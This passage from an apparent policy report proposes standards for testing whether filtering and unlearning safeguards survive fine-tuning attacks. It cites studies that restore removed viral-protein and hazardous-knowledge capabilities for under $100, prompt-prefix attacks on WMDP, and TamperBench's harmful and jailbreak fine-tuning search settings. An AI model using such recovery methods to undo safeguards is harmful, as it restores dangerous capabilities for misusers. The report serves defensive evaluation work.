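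The researchers trained models from scratch at five sizes: 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, they trained one model, the unfiltered twin, on the full database of 49.5 million protein sequences and the others on filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it removed | Sequences removed | Share of database |
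|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins of virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins of virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the full database and the versions produced by the two strictest filters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, with a greater effect on larger models, and barely changed their performance on other proteins.

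The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the removed viral sequences for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a model as recovered at the first checkpoint where it matched or beat its unfiltered counterpart on a given measure. They scored most models only every 500 steps, so they reported the computation needed for recovery as a range, from the amount used by the last checkpoint before recovery to the amount used by the first checkpoint after it. The table shows the main results in exaFLOPs.

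| Model size | Predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins | Predicting effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | below 0.04 | below 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery therefore cost between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering does not stop someone who has modest computing resources and the relevant data, although the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

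That last suggestion needs some care, because much of the increase comes from larger models using more computation per token. A model with 3 billion parameters uses 4.1 times as much as one with 650 million. The 650-million-parameter model needed 0.9 to 1.05 billion tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion. These ranges overlap, so the larger model may not have needed any more text. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, however, the number of tokens did rise, from at most 0.4 billion to at least 0.9 billion. According to the paper, larger models learn faster per step but start further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Each combination of size and filter was tested with only one trained model, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

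The interval for the largest model is wide because the team scored it at only four checkpoints (500, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000 steps). The last two correspond to 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. The model was still below its twin's level at 3,000 steps and had reached it by 5,000, so if the researchers had stopped at 3,000, they would have reported that filtering withstood the attack. The smallest models recovered before the first checkpoint, so the study can give only an upper limit on the compute they needed.

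A standard could avoid both problems by spacing checkpoints by a constant factor instead of a constant number of steps. If each checkpoint comes at 1.5 times the computation of the one before, starting from a very small amount, the upper end of every interval is at most 1.5 times the lower end.

The choice of measure changed the cost as much as the choice of model. The amino-acid figures in the table come from proteins of unclassified viruses and of phages, which infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, these took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover. Proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6, and those of influenza A and other human viruses recovered by the first checkpoint. A regulator that took the headline figure as the cost of misuse would overestimate that cost several times over. Anyone reporting a recovery cost needs to specify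 the measure used, which should be the one closest to the harm.

### The disputed 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens. By the same arithmetic, that takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs. At the speed and price above, the run would take 10.4 hours and cost $42.

Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar figure using a different method. The original paper reports about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which they take as the total for four runs. One run that changes all the weights would then need about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 per processor-hour. The original wording is ambiguous, and if each run took 17 hours, one run would cost $170. The calculation from first principles supports the lower figure.

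O'Brien and colleagues state in their summary that every model improved during fine-tuning, but that the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered twin at the end. These results do not support the claim in Maiwald and colleagues' introduction that it took up to 305 million tokens to recover the lost performance, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The $42 or $50 is therefore the price of an incomplete recovery. Full recovery with the same text and settings would cost more, and nobody has measured how much more.

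The fine-tuning budget is easy to confuse with the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover a capability. Testers should therefore report how much fine-tuning they did, whether the model recovered the capability and, if it did, at which checkpoint. If it did not, they can conclude only that, under the test's conditions, recovery takes more fine-tuning than the budget allowed.

### Starting from the misuser

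One way to set the budget is to estimate what a plausible misuser could spend. This suits the cost claim and lets people without technical training debate the budget, since they can form a view on whether the main concern is a lone person or a funded group.

For its test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an adversary with perhaps seven figures to spend on computation. At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 H100-hours. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 H100-hours to pretrain one of their models, so the same money would pay for sixteen such models without any filter. Nobody with that budget would bother to repair a filtered model of this size. A sensible recovery budget therefore can't exceed the cost of training the same model without the filter, which is low for small models. For a frontier model, whose pretraining costs far more than $1 million, OpenAI's figure could make sense.

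The budget also needs a minimum. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands, at very little extra cost. A budget of a few dozen steps would therefore not represent a realistic misuser. A test with that budget might still help to show that a capability was suppressed, but passing it would be almost no evidence of how much recovery would cost.

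The approach is uncomfortable for developers because none of the studies in this section shows a safeguard that withstands even $1,000 of training. The newest method they cover shows that a large relative improvement need not make recovery expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step that deliberately increased the model's error on some of the removed documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.03 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match the error on such text of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. The new method raised this to 2.09 million.

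That is a twentyfold improvement, and the margin over filtering grew with model size. But training a model that small on 2.09 million tokens takes only 0.013 exaFLOPs, which an H100 at the speed assumed above would finish in about 38 seconds, at a cost of 4 cents. A regulator that set the budget at $100 would have failed both models without learning which safeguard was better.

### A share of the training computation

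A regulator could instead allow the tester a fixed percentage of the computation used for pretraining. The budget would grow automatically with the model, and the regulator wouldn't have to make assumptions about a hypothetical misuser.

The evidence does not support setting the budget at any particular percentage of pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens rose with model size. Part of this disagreement arises because the two studies scaled pretraining data differently. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models were all pretrained on the same number of tokens, so a larger model that needed more tokens to recover also needed a larger share. In the other study, larger models were pretrained on more tokens,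 so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share.

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 2.3 billion tokens for the smallest model and 21 billion for the largest. With their method, the fine-tuning needed for recovery rose from 0.39 million tokens for the smallest model to 2.09 million for the largest, but fell from 0.017% to 0.010% of pretraining tokens. The safeguard would therefore appear stronger in larger models under a rule based on tokens, but weaker under one based on shares.

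A fixed share also makes the misuser's assumed budget grow with the developer's pretraining computation, although training a larger model does not give misusers more money. One-thousandth of the pretraining computation of the 6.9-billion-parameter model is about 23 exaFLOPs, or $75. One-thousandth of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, is 10,000 exaFLOPs, or $33,000. The rule would also give developers a reason to underreport their computation, since a lower figure would make the test easier.

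The share is still worth reporting. It shows how much smaller the budget for recovery is than the budget for training a model from scratch, which helps a regulator judge whether the safeguard changes a misuser's options.

### A ladder of budgets

In the third approach, the tester fine-tunes the model at a series of budgets, each ten times the last, and reports the score at every one, so there is no need to choose a single budget at the start. Plotting the scores against computation gives a recovery curve. The table shows what these budgets would mean for two model sizes, using the same speed and price as before.

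| Budget | Tokens, 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens, 70-billion-parameter model | H100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 exaFLOPs | 2.4 million | 0.24 million | 5 minutes | $0.33 |
| 1 exaFLOP | 24 million | 2.4 million | 50 minutes | $3.30 |
| 10 exaFLOPs | 240 million | 24 million | 8 hours | $33 |
| 100 exaFLOPs | 2.4 billion | 240 million | 83 hours | $330 |
| 1,000 exaFLOPs | 24 billion | 2.4 billion | 830 hours | $3,300 |

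A ladder of fine-tuning budgets suits a regulator that has to test different claims. The low budgets help reveal suppressed capabilities, and the high ones measure the cost of teaching the model the subject. If the regulator later decides that its imagined misuser has $300 instead of $30, it can use results it already has. The ladder would also have distinguished between Glarou and Jaggi's two models, provided it started low enough.

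Doing a separate run for each budget gives a fairer result than doing only the longest run and reading the smaller budgets from its checkpoints. Training programs usually lower the learning rate gradually over the whole planned run. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, reduced theirs to a tenth of its peak over 5,000 steps. At step 500 of such a run, the model has trained at nearly the full learning rate throughout, and a run planned to end at step 500 might have done better. The separate runs add little computation. If each budget is ten times the one below it, all the runs together take about 1.11 times the computation of the largest one. Checkpoints within each run are still useful for narrowing the interval.

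The table also shows a weakness of FLOP limits. With the same computation, the larger model is trained on only a tenth as much text, so a single limit gives the weakest test to the largest and probably most dangerous models. The regulator can correct for this by setting a minimum number of tokens at each budget and allowing computation above the limit when a large model needs it to reach that minimum.

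A regulator that uses a ladder still has to tell developers which budget their models must withstand. If it published only the curves, readers would have to choose for themselves. The most workable approach is probably to run the full ladder for every model and base the deciding budget on a misuser's resources, capped at the cost of training the unfiltered twin. The regulator also has to say whether the limit applies to each trial or to the whole hyperparameter search, because a search of 20 trials costs 20 times as much as one.

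### Costs that computation leaves out

The prices above are all for a misuser who already has suitable text. Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing data. They consider this reasonable for protein models, because most protein sequences are public, but warn that it may not be for other models.

For dangerous knowledge in ordinary language, data could cost far more than computation. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and the accompanying collections of papers. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that a misuser might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to get good fine-tuning data, and that hazardous material could be harder to assemble than this harmless proxy. On that view, the cost of a $50 run excludes what someone else had already paid for the text.

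However, the $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, which a misuser would not need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how the effort put into a dataset relates to how well it works. Data is also a one-time cost. Once someone has compiled and shared a good dataset, everyone else can use it for free, and an open-weight model will still be available when that happens. A safety standard should therefore give the tester the data for free and leave its price out of the budget. A regulator that believes data is scarce can record the scarcity as a separate reason for accepting a model, and withdraw that reason if the data becomes public.

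The amount of available text also limits how large a budget is worth testing. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 exaFLOPs would take sixteen passes through the 150 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. Each extra pass teaches the model less, so above some level a larger budget adds little to the test unless the tester also has more text.

### The European threshold for modified models

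European law already has a compute threshold for fine-tuning, which might seem usable as a budget. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes its provider, with legal duties for the modification. The law firm Freshfields reports that if the original figure is unknown and cannot be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

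These limits are far too high for a recovery test, because a tester with that much compute would in effect be pretraining the model again. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million at the prices above, and a third of 10²³ costs $110,000. The 305-million-token run used about one six-hundredth of the compute that the one-third rule would allow for that model.

The threshold has another purpose, which is to determine who has to document a model. The European Commission set it high so that most people who adapt models would not have to. As a result, the rules for modifiers don't protect against cheap recovery, because a person can restore a dangerous capability for $50 and remain far below the threshold.

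The European rules are more useful as a template for reporting. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold should report the computation in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. A recovery test could use the same format, so that developers would not have to learn a second way of counting.

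### Revising the budget

A budget in FLOP stays the same while the cost of those operations changes. If the price of computation halves every two years, a recovery that costs $10,000 when a model is released would cost $2,500 four years later. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the regulator has to decide at release how many years the safeguard should last. To protect against a misuser with $10,000 four years after release, the test in this example would need four times the computation that $10,000 buys at release.

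Better training methods have the same effect as lower prices, but they are harder to predict. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one method, fine-tuning all the weights, and think that cheaper attacks may exist. A budget based on today's methods could suddenly become too generous to developers if someone published a better method.

The AI Act lets the European Commission change its computation thresholds through secondary legislation when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, without amending the law itself. A recovery standard could follow this precedent by defining the misuser by money and skill in the main text and putting the resulting number of FLOP in an annex, with the date, price and processor speed it is based on. The regulator would recalculate the number every year, and sooner if researchers demonstrated a much cheaper method.

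Each revision should add larger budgets to the ladder and keep the existing ones, so that results from different years remain comparable. Developers also need to know the deciding budget before testing begins. The version of the annex in force when a developer submits a model should therefore apply until the regulator reaches its verdict, unless new evidence shows that the old budget misses a recovery method that needs few resources.

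## Choosing the fine-tuning data

The recovery budget limits how much text the tester may use, but the meaning of the result depends on the text's content. If a model shows expert knowledge of virology after training on cookery articles, it must have had that knowledge already, whereas after training on virology papers, it may have learned it from them. The tester has four main choices, listed here in order of how much of the subject they contain.

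| Fine-tuning data | What a rise in the score shows | What a flat score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | The capability was suppressed | Whether more relevant text would restore it |
| Harmless text from the same field | The capability was probably suppressed, unless the text taught a general skill that the questions reward | Whether hazardous text would restore it |
| Part of the hazardous data, with the rest held back for scoring | The capability was suppressed, if nobody could infer the held-back items from the others | Whether the developer hid each item separately |
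| All of the hazardous data | How much training gives the model the capability, whether or not it had it before | Whether a larger budget or better settings would succeed |

Data near the top of the table gives clearer evidence about whether the model lacks the capability. To estimate how much effort it would take to recover the capability, data near the bottom is better, because a misuser would train on the most useful text available. A regulator that wants to assess both needs at least two data sets.

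Fine-tuning on unrelated text can be enough to expose a weak safeguard, as O'Brien and colleagues found with Wikipedia. Some unlearned models recover the removed capability after training only on data they were meant to retain. But if the score doesn't rise after such training, the tester has learned little about how strong the safeguard is.

Fine-tuning on harmless text from the same field usually restores more of the capability, but the gain is harder to interpret. Maiwald and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter protein model without viral proteins, then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions about viral mutations also improved. On one set of viral measurements, fine-tuning closed 63% of the gap to the matching model trained on unfiltered data, and on a second set it closed 33%.

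This model had become better at predicting the effects of mutations in general; it had no suppressed knowledge of viruses to recover. The same training also improved its unfiltered twin, so the gap between the two shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.116 to 0.091 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. A tester who looked only at the filtered model would have mistaken most of this general improvement for recovery.

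### How a test can teach the answers

Information injection happens when the test teaches the model the very thing it is meant to detect. It takes four steps:

1. A training text states a fact, or enough for a reader to infer it.
2. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts this text better.
3. A scoring question asks for the same fact, and the model answers from what it has just learned.
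4. The tester sees a higher score and concludes that the capability was suppressed.

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-choice questions and the training text happens to answer 200 of them. A model that knows nothing about the subject scores about 25% by guessing. If it learns those 200 answers and guesses the rest, it gets about 400 right and scores 40%. The 15-point rise looks like recovery, although the model had no knowledge of the subject before this training.

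In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in TOFU, a popular benchmark of invented facts about 200 fictitious writers. They produced ten multiple-choice questions about each writer and used a small model, Phi-1.5, which couldn't have known the facts because it was released before the benchmark. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on questions it had not seen.

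The paper attributes the rise to spurious correlations, meaning accidental patterns that make some answers predictable from others. A simpler cause may also contribute. With ten questions per writer, a random split can put the same person in both the training and the scoring set. Either way, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have wrongly attributed it to faulty unlearning.

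Prompts can also inject information. An earlier attack on an unlearned model used an automated search to find a 100-token prefix that raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimated whether such a prefix could hold the answers. Choosing one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so the prefix can hold about 1,500 bits.

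The prefix had room for the answers but may not have contained them, because the search had used fewer than ten questions. The researchers therefore tried to put answers into a prefix deliberately. They trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a prefix. This prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

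They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, which is plausible but not certain. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so the prefix may have helped it use knowledge it already had. The prefix may also have encouraged a shortcut, such as always choosing the longest answer.

The paper concludes from these results that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible, a principle of *minimal information injection*. The paper recommends that testers disclose an "injection budget", such as the number of bits available to the attacker, and keep to a fixed limit.

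Counting bits may work for short prompts, but it can't limit injection in a fine-tuning test. At 15 bits per token, the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used could carry about 4.6 billion bits, while the answers to their 868 filtered questions take up only 1,736 bits. Any useful training set could hold the answers many times over, so a standard for fine-tuning has to control the content of the text.

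### Training on some facts and scoring others

A design published a year earlier, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), does this. It randomly divides the facts that a developer wants to remove into a training set, T, and a scoring set, V. The developer applies unlearning to both sets, and the tester then fine-tunes the model on T and scores it on V. If the facts are independent, training on T can't teach the model the facts in V. But if the developer has merely suppressed the whole subject, training on T should also restore the model's access to the facts in V.

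Independent here means that nobody could realistically guess one fact from the others. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has fully removed the fact only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so accuracy on V after training on T serves as an estimate.

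Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions grouped into categories with little in common, and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. They trained the models on 628 questions and scored them on 157. With every method, the unlearned models then reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training, as long as unlearning had reduced their accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

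A fourth set contained the birthdays of invented people, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. RMU again failed to remove the facts, but models unlearned with the other two methods reached less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. Facts that a model learned during fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. A regulator that tries out its test on facts taught by fine-tuning could therefore overestimate how well a safeguard works.

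The birthdays did allow a clean check for injection. The researchers gave the same training to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. The difference is slightly larger than the paper's 5.5-point margin of error, but choosing the best result from several settings tends to inflate the score. There is little sign that training on some birthdays taught the model the others.

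The design could miss a developer who hides each fact separately, because training on T would then leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tested this case by teaching a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then suppressing some of those birthdays using only the second half. The model had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, which should have forced it to hide specific people's birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but training on T quickly restored it to 83%. This result is reassuring, but Deeb and Roger warn that the design may still fail if different parts of a model hide different facts.

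Researchers have since used the split to develop more resistant methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied the split to an 8-billion-parameter model that originally answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. Its new technique, MCU, targets the less dominant components of a model's internal representations. An existing technique, CIR, removes the dominant components from each training update. MLP breaking, another unlearning method, disrupts the outputs of certain layers.

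| Method | After unlearning | After training on T | Share of original accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 56% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

The last column shows the ratio of the two scores after subtracting 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, from each. Without this correction, a model that only guessed would appear to have kept 43% of the original accuracy. A standard should require the correction, especially for comparing strong safeguards, because models with those safeguards score close to the guessing rate.

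The older methods still fail, so the 2024 finding about them largely holds. The best new combination resists relearning much better, but the model may still contain the knowledge. The method places its changes where relearning reverses them slowly, and the theory behind it predicts low recovery when training is limited. A tester who sees low recovery should therefore fine-tune on the full hazardous data and measure how much training recovery takes.

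The split also works only for facts. Deeb and Roger found the original WMDP questions unsuitable because some of them tested skills and others relied on the same pieces of information. Programming, their example of a skill, is hard to divide into independent halves, and planning a laboratory experiment probably is too. For such skills, the tester has to accept some injection and measure it by giving the same training to a reference model.

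### How closely the text should match the subject

BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), provides training sets with three degrees of relatedness to the unlearned subject. For WMDP, the closest set contains text that is loosely related to the hazardous material but doesn't answer the questions. The middle set covers college biology, and the most distant is 20 paragraphs of *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. For RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, the sets cover films and celebrities, car brands, and the same filler.

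The scores below measure how much of the original model's answer reappears, in the same order, in the new answer. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the unwanted text, NPO treats that text as answers to avoid, and SCRUB trains the model to diverge from the original model on that text.

| Subject and method | After unlearning | Closest text | Middle text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
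| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Famous people, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Text closer to the removed knowledge usually restored more of it. But people can't always judge closeness in advance. For the NPO model, text about car brands did slightly better than text about celebrities. The paper also states that relearning raised the score in every case, but its own figures show that filler text lowered it for all three methods on famous people.

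The scores are better evidence of which text is effective than of what the models knew. They measure similarity to an earlier answer, which may be wrong. Gradient ascent had also left the WMDP model producing very unnatural text, so part of its improvement may come from writing normal sentences again. The study didn't include a model that had never seen the material, so it can't distinguish recovered knowledge from knowledge injected by the fine-tuning.

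In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues checked whether retroviruses were driving their estimates of recovery cost. This one family accounted for about 77.5% of the damage that filtering all viral proteins did to the largest model's language modelling. They removed retroviruses from the fine-tuning data, which cut it from 434,907 sequences to 422,204, and from the human-virus proteins used for scoring. Performance on the remaining families recovered at a similar cost.

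The cost estimates therefore did not depend on retroviruses. But the run doesn't show whether training on other viruses restores knowledge of retroviruses, because the researchers had removed retroviruses from the main comparison. A test of that would leave retroviruses out of the training data but keep them in the scoring data, as Deeb and Roger do with facts. Other results in the study suggest that little would transfer, because filtering out only some viral families mostly hurt performance on those families. The models seem to have needed data from each family to learn it well.

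### Amount and mixture

More data makes a stronger test, though the gain may be small. *TamperBench* compared 64 harmful examples with 3,000 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, running 70 trials with each. Its score for harmful answers, which runs from 0 to 1, reached about 0.63 with the small set and about 0.7 with the large one. This experiment removed refusals, which takes very little data. A model that has to relearn a subject would probably benefit much more from the extra examples, so this result doesn't justify using only 64 in a recovery test.

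The proportion of hazardous text can matter more. *TamperBench* included a weakened version of its fine-tuning attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. The defence Booster, tuned against this weaker attack, kept one model's harmfulness score at 0.07. Under the full attack, every model with that defence scored at least 0.82. The weakened version changed both the length and the mixture, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But a standard that fixes only the total number of tokens would let a tester dilute the hazardous data until almost any safeguard passed.

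The format of the fine-tuning data also affects the result. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models tended to recover from fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, either questions or running text. Scoring also mattered. With the automated prompt attack, the model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when it only had to pick a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. A model that improves only at picking letters may have just learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

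These findings suggest the following rules for the fine-tuning data:

- *Split by fact.* All questions that depend on the same fact, person or document go into either the training set or the scoring set. For tests of cost, the training text may cover the whole subject, but it should not contain the scoring questions.
- *Check for overlap.* The tester searches for shared wording, then has a capable model answer the scoring questions with and without the training text in front of it. If the text supplies an answer, a test of absence drops the question. Finally, the tester runs the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge.
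- *Fix the amount and the mixture.* The standard states the number of different tokens, how often the tester may repeat them, and what share is hazardous.
- *Use more than one source and format.* The tester runs at least two independently compiled sets, one of questions and one of running text, and reports each result separately, because an average could hide a safeguard that fails on one of them.

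### Who holds the data

The documents a developer filtered out of its pretraining data make an excellent fine-tuning set. The regulator should require the developer to keep these documents and deposit a copy, since no outsider could easily reconstruct them. But this set leaves out whatever the filter missed, and the developer chose what went into it. An independent body should therefore compile a second set and write the scoring questions.

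The safest way to use hazardous data is for a government institute or accredited laboratory to hold it, receive the model's weights, run the training and release only the scores. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar with its own prompt attack in Che and colleagues' study. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust the laboratory with its weights.

If the capability returns, the laboratory will have produced a dangerous model. The standard should require the laboratory to store the fine-tuned weights as securely as the data, and to delete them once the developer can no longer appeal. These weights include intermediate checkpoints and LoRA's added weights, which anyone with the original model can combine with it.

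Most laboratories can practise without hazardous data. They can remove a harmless subject, such as the dates of historical events, from a model by unlearning or data filtering, then check whether they all measure the same recovery. This proxy can show that a laboratory follows the procedure correctly, but not whether a particular developer's safeguard works, unless the developer applied the same safeguard to the proxy subject. Evaluating a real model requires data much closer to the hazard.

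Some sets will eventually leak. Later models may then memorise the answers to public scoring questions during pretraining, and misusers would not have to collect any training text that leaked. The regulator should prepare several equivalent sets from the start, run them all on the same few models to compare scores, and keep the spares sealed. After a leak, it can stop using the affected set for any model trained since, and earlier results remain valid. Shuffling the same facts between T and V would not help, because the facts would still be public. Keeping the sets secret also makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

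The regulator can still publish the number of documents and tokens, the formats, the broad subject area, the results of the overlap checks and a few harmless sample questions. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each set, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Laboratories can then confirm that they used the same version without revealing its contents. The texts and the scoring questions should stay confidential, and so should the list of titles, because someone planning misuse could use it as a reading list.

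Maiwald and colleagues similarly described their methods in detail but did not release the model weights, the filtered or withheld data, or the fine-tuning code. However, all of their protein data came from public sources, so a skilled team could rebuild much of it. When the hazardous material is already public, confidentiality mainly protects the test.

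## Fixing the hyperparameter search

Two laboratories with the same budget and data can still reach opposite verdicts, because each has to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate. A standard that prescribes one setting for everyone would not work well, and neither would one that lets testers try settings until they are satisfied.

### One setting is too few

Recovery depends heavily on the learning rate. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) repeated a relearning test at a rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵, and the retraining barely changed scores on the WMDP biology questions. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that too low a rate recovers nothing and too high a rate destroys the model. The optimizer, the rule that turns the measured error into weight changes, mattered even more. Three of the five optimizer settings in that study were useless as tests. Every model lost its general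 ability when trained with an optimizer called Adafactor. No model recovered anything with SGD, a simple optimizer, so a laboratory that used only SGD would have passed them all.

The right learning rate also depends on the training text. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), harmful text undid unlearning at rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and harmless text at rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

Some recent tests still use a single setting. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* trains every model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for five passes over 50 documents. It uses one setting to limit compute and keep the models comparable. It acknowledges that a stronger run would recover more from every model, so it claims only to rank them. However, a regulator needs to know how much retraining a model withstands, and even the ranking could change if different unlearning methods need different learning rates.

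Work on ordinary training suggests that no single hyperparameter setting will suit every model. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 100 settings of each of four algorithms on the nine tasks in AlgoPerf, a benchmark that compares how quickly algorithms train a fixed set of models. The learning rate was consistently among the two most important hyperparameters. For one algorithm, the best learning rates on a medical-imaging task didn't overlap with the best rates on two other tasks. The best single setting for all nine tasks kept only 41.5% to 65.5% of the speed achieved by tuning for each task.

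Those tasks differ more from one another than two language models do, and the figures measure training speed. But the researchers chose the single setting after seeing the results on all nine tasks, whereas a regulator would have to choose one for models that don't exist yet.

### An open-ended search depends on the tester

If testers can search however they like, a model may pass only because they stopped searching early. *TamperBench* cites a review that found developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguard, the best withstood only several hundred steps. The developers may still have been honest, since anyone who wants a model to pass has little reason to keep searching once it passes.

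Readers usually can't check how hard a team searched. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 randomly chosen papers from a language-technology conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

The number of trials in a search can also reverse a conclusion. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings on each of two text classifiers, a simple statistical model and a neural network. The statistical model did better on average when the search had fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network did better with more. Similarly, one safeguard could look stronger than another after five trials and weaker after fifty.

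### TamperBench's protocol

TamperBench has the most developed search protocol so far. The version for KDD 2026, a data-science conference, tests 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. It modifies each model in nine ways:

- two fine-tune on harmful examples, with all weights or with LoRA;
- one fine-tunes on harmful examples in French;
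- three combine harmful examples with different jailbreak prompts, a method called jailbreak-tuning;
- two fine-tune on harmless text, with all weights or with LoRA;
- one leaves the weights alone and optimises the numerical representation of the prompt.

The last method takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so the team used one published setting for it. For each of the other eight methods, the team ran 40 trials per model, or 6,720 trials in all. Every fine-tuning method drew its settings from the same declared search space.

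| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with each factor of ten equally likely |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Change in learning rate during the run | None, or a gradual fall |
| Prompt format | Three templates |
| Size of LoRA's added weights (LoRA only) | Four sizes |
| Examples per batch | 16 per processor |
| Optimizer | AdamW |

A program called Optuna chose the settings for each trial based on the results of earlier ones. The team then discarded every trial in which general ability had fallen by more than 10% and selected the most harmful model that remained. It measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects with up to ten answer options per question. It measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and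 convincing the answer is.

Even this declaration can be read in different ways. The rule sets 16 examples per processor, so a laboratory with four processors would use batches of 64. The search space also specifies one pass through the data, which takes only about 85 steps for 1,350 examples in batches of 16. A second laboratory would have to know whether the one-pass limit or the 1,024-step limit takes precedence.

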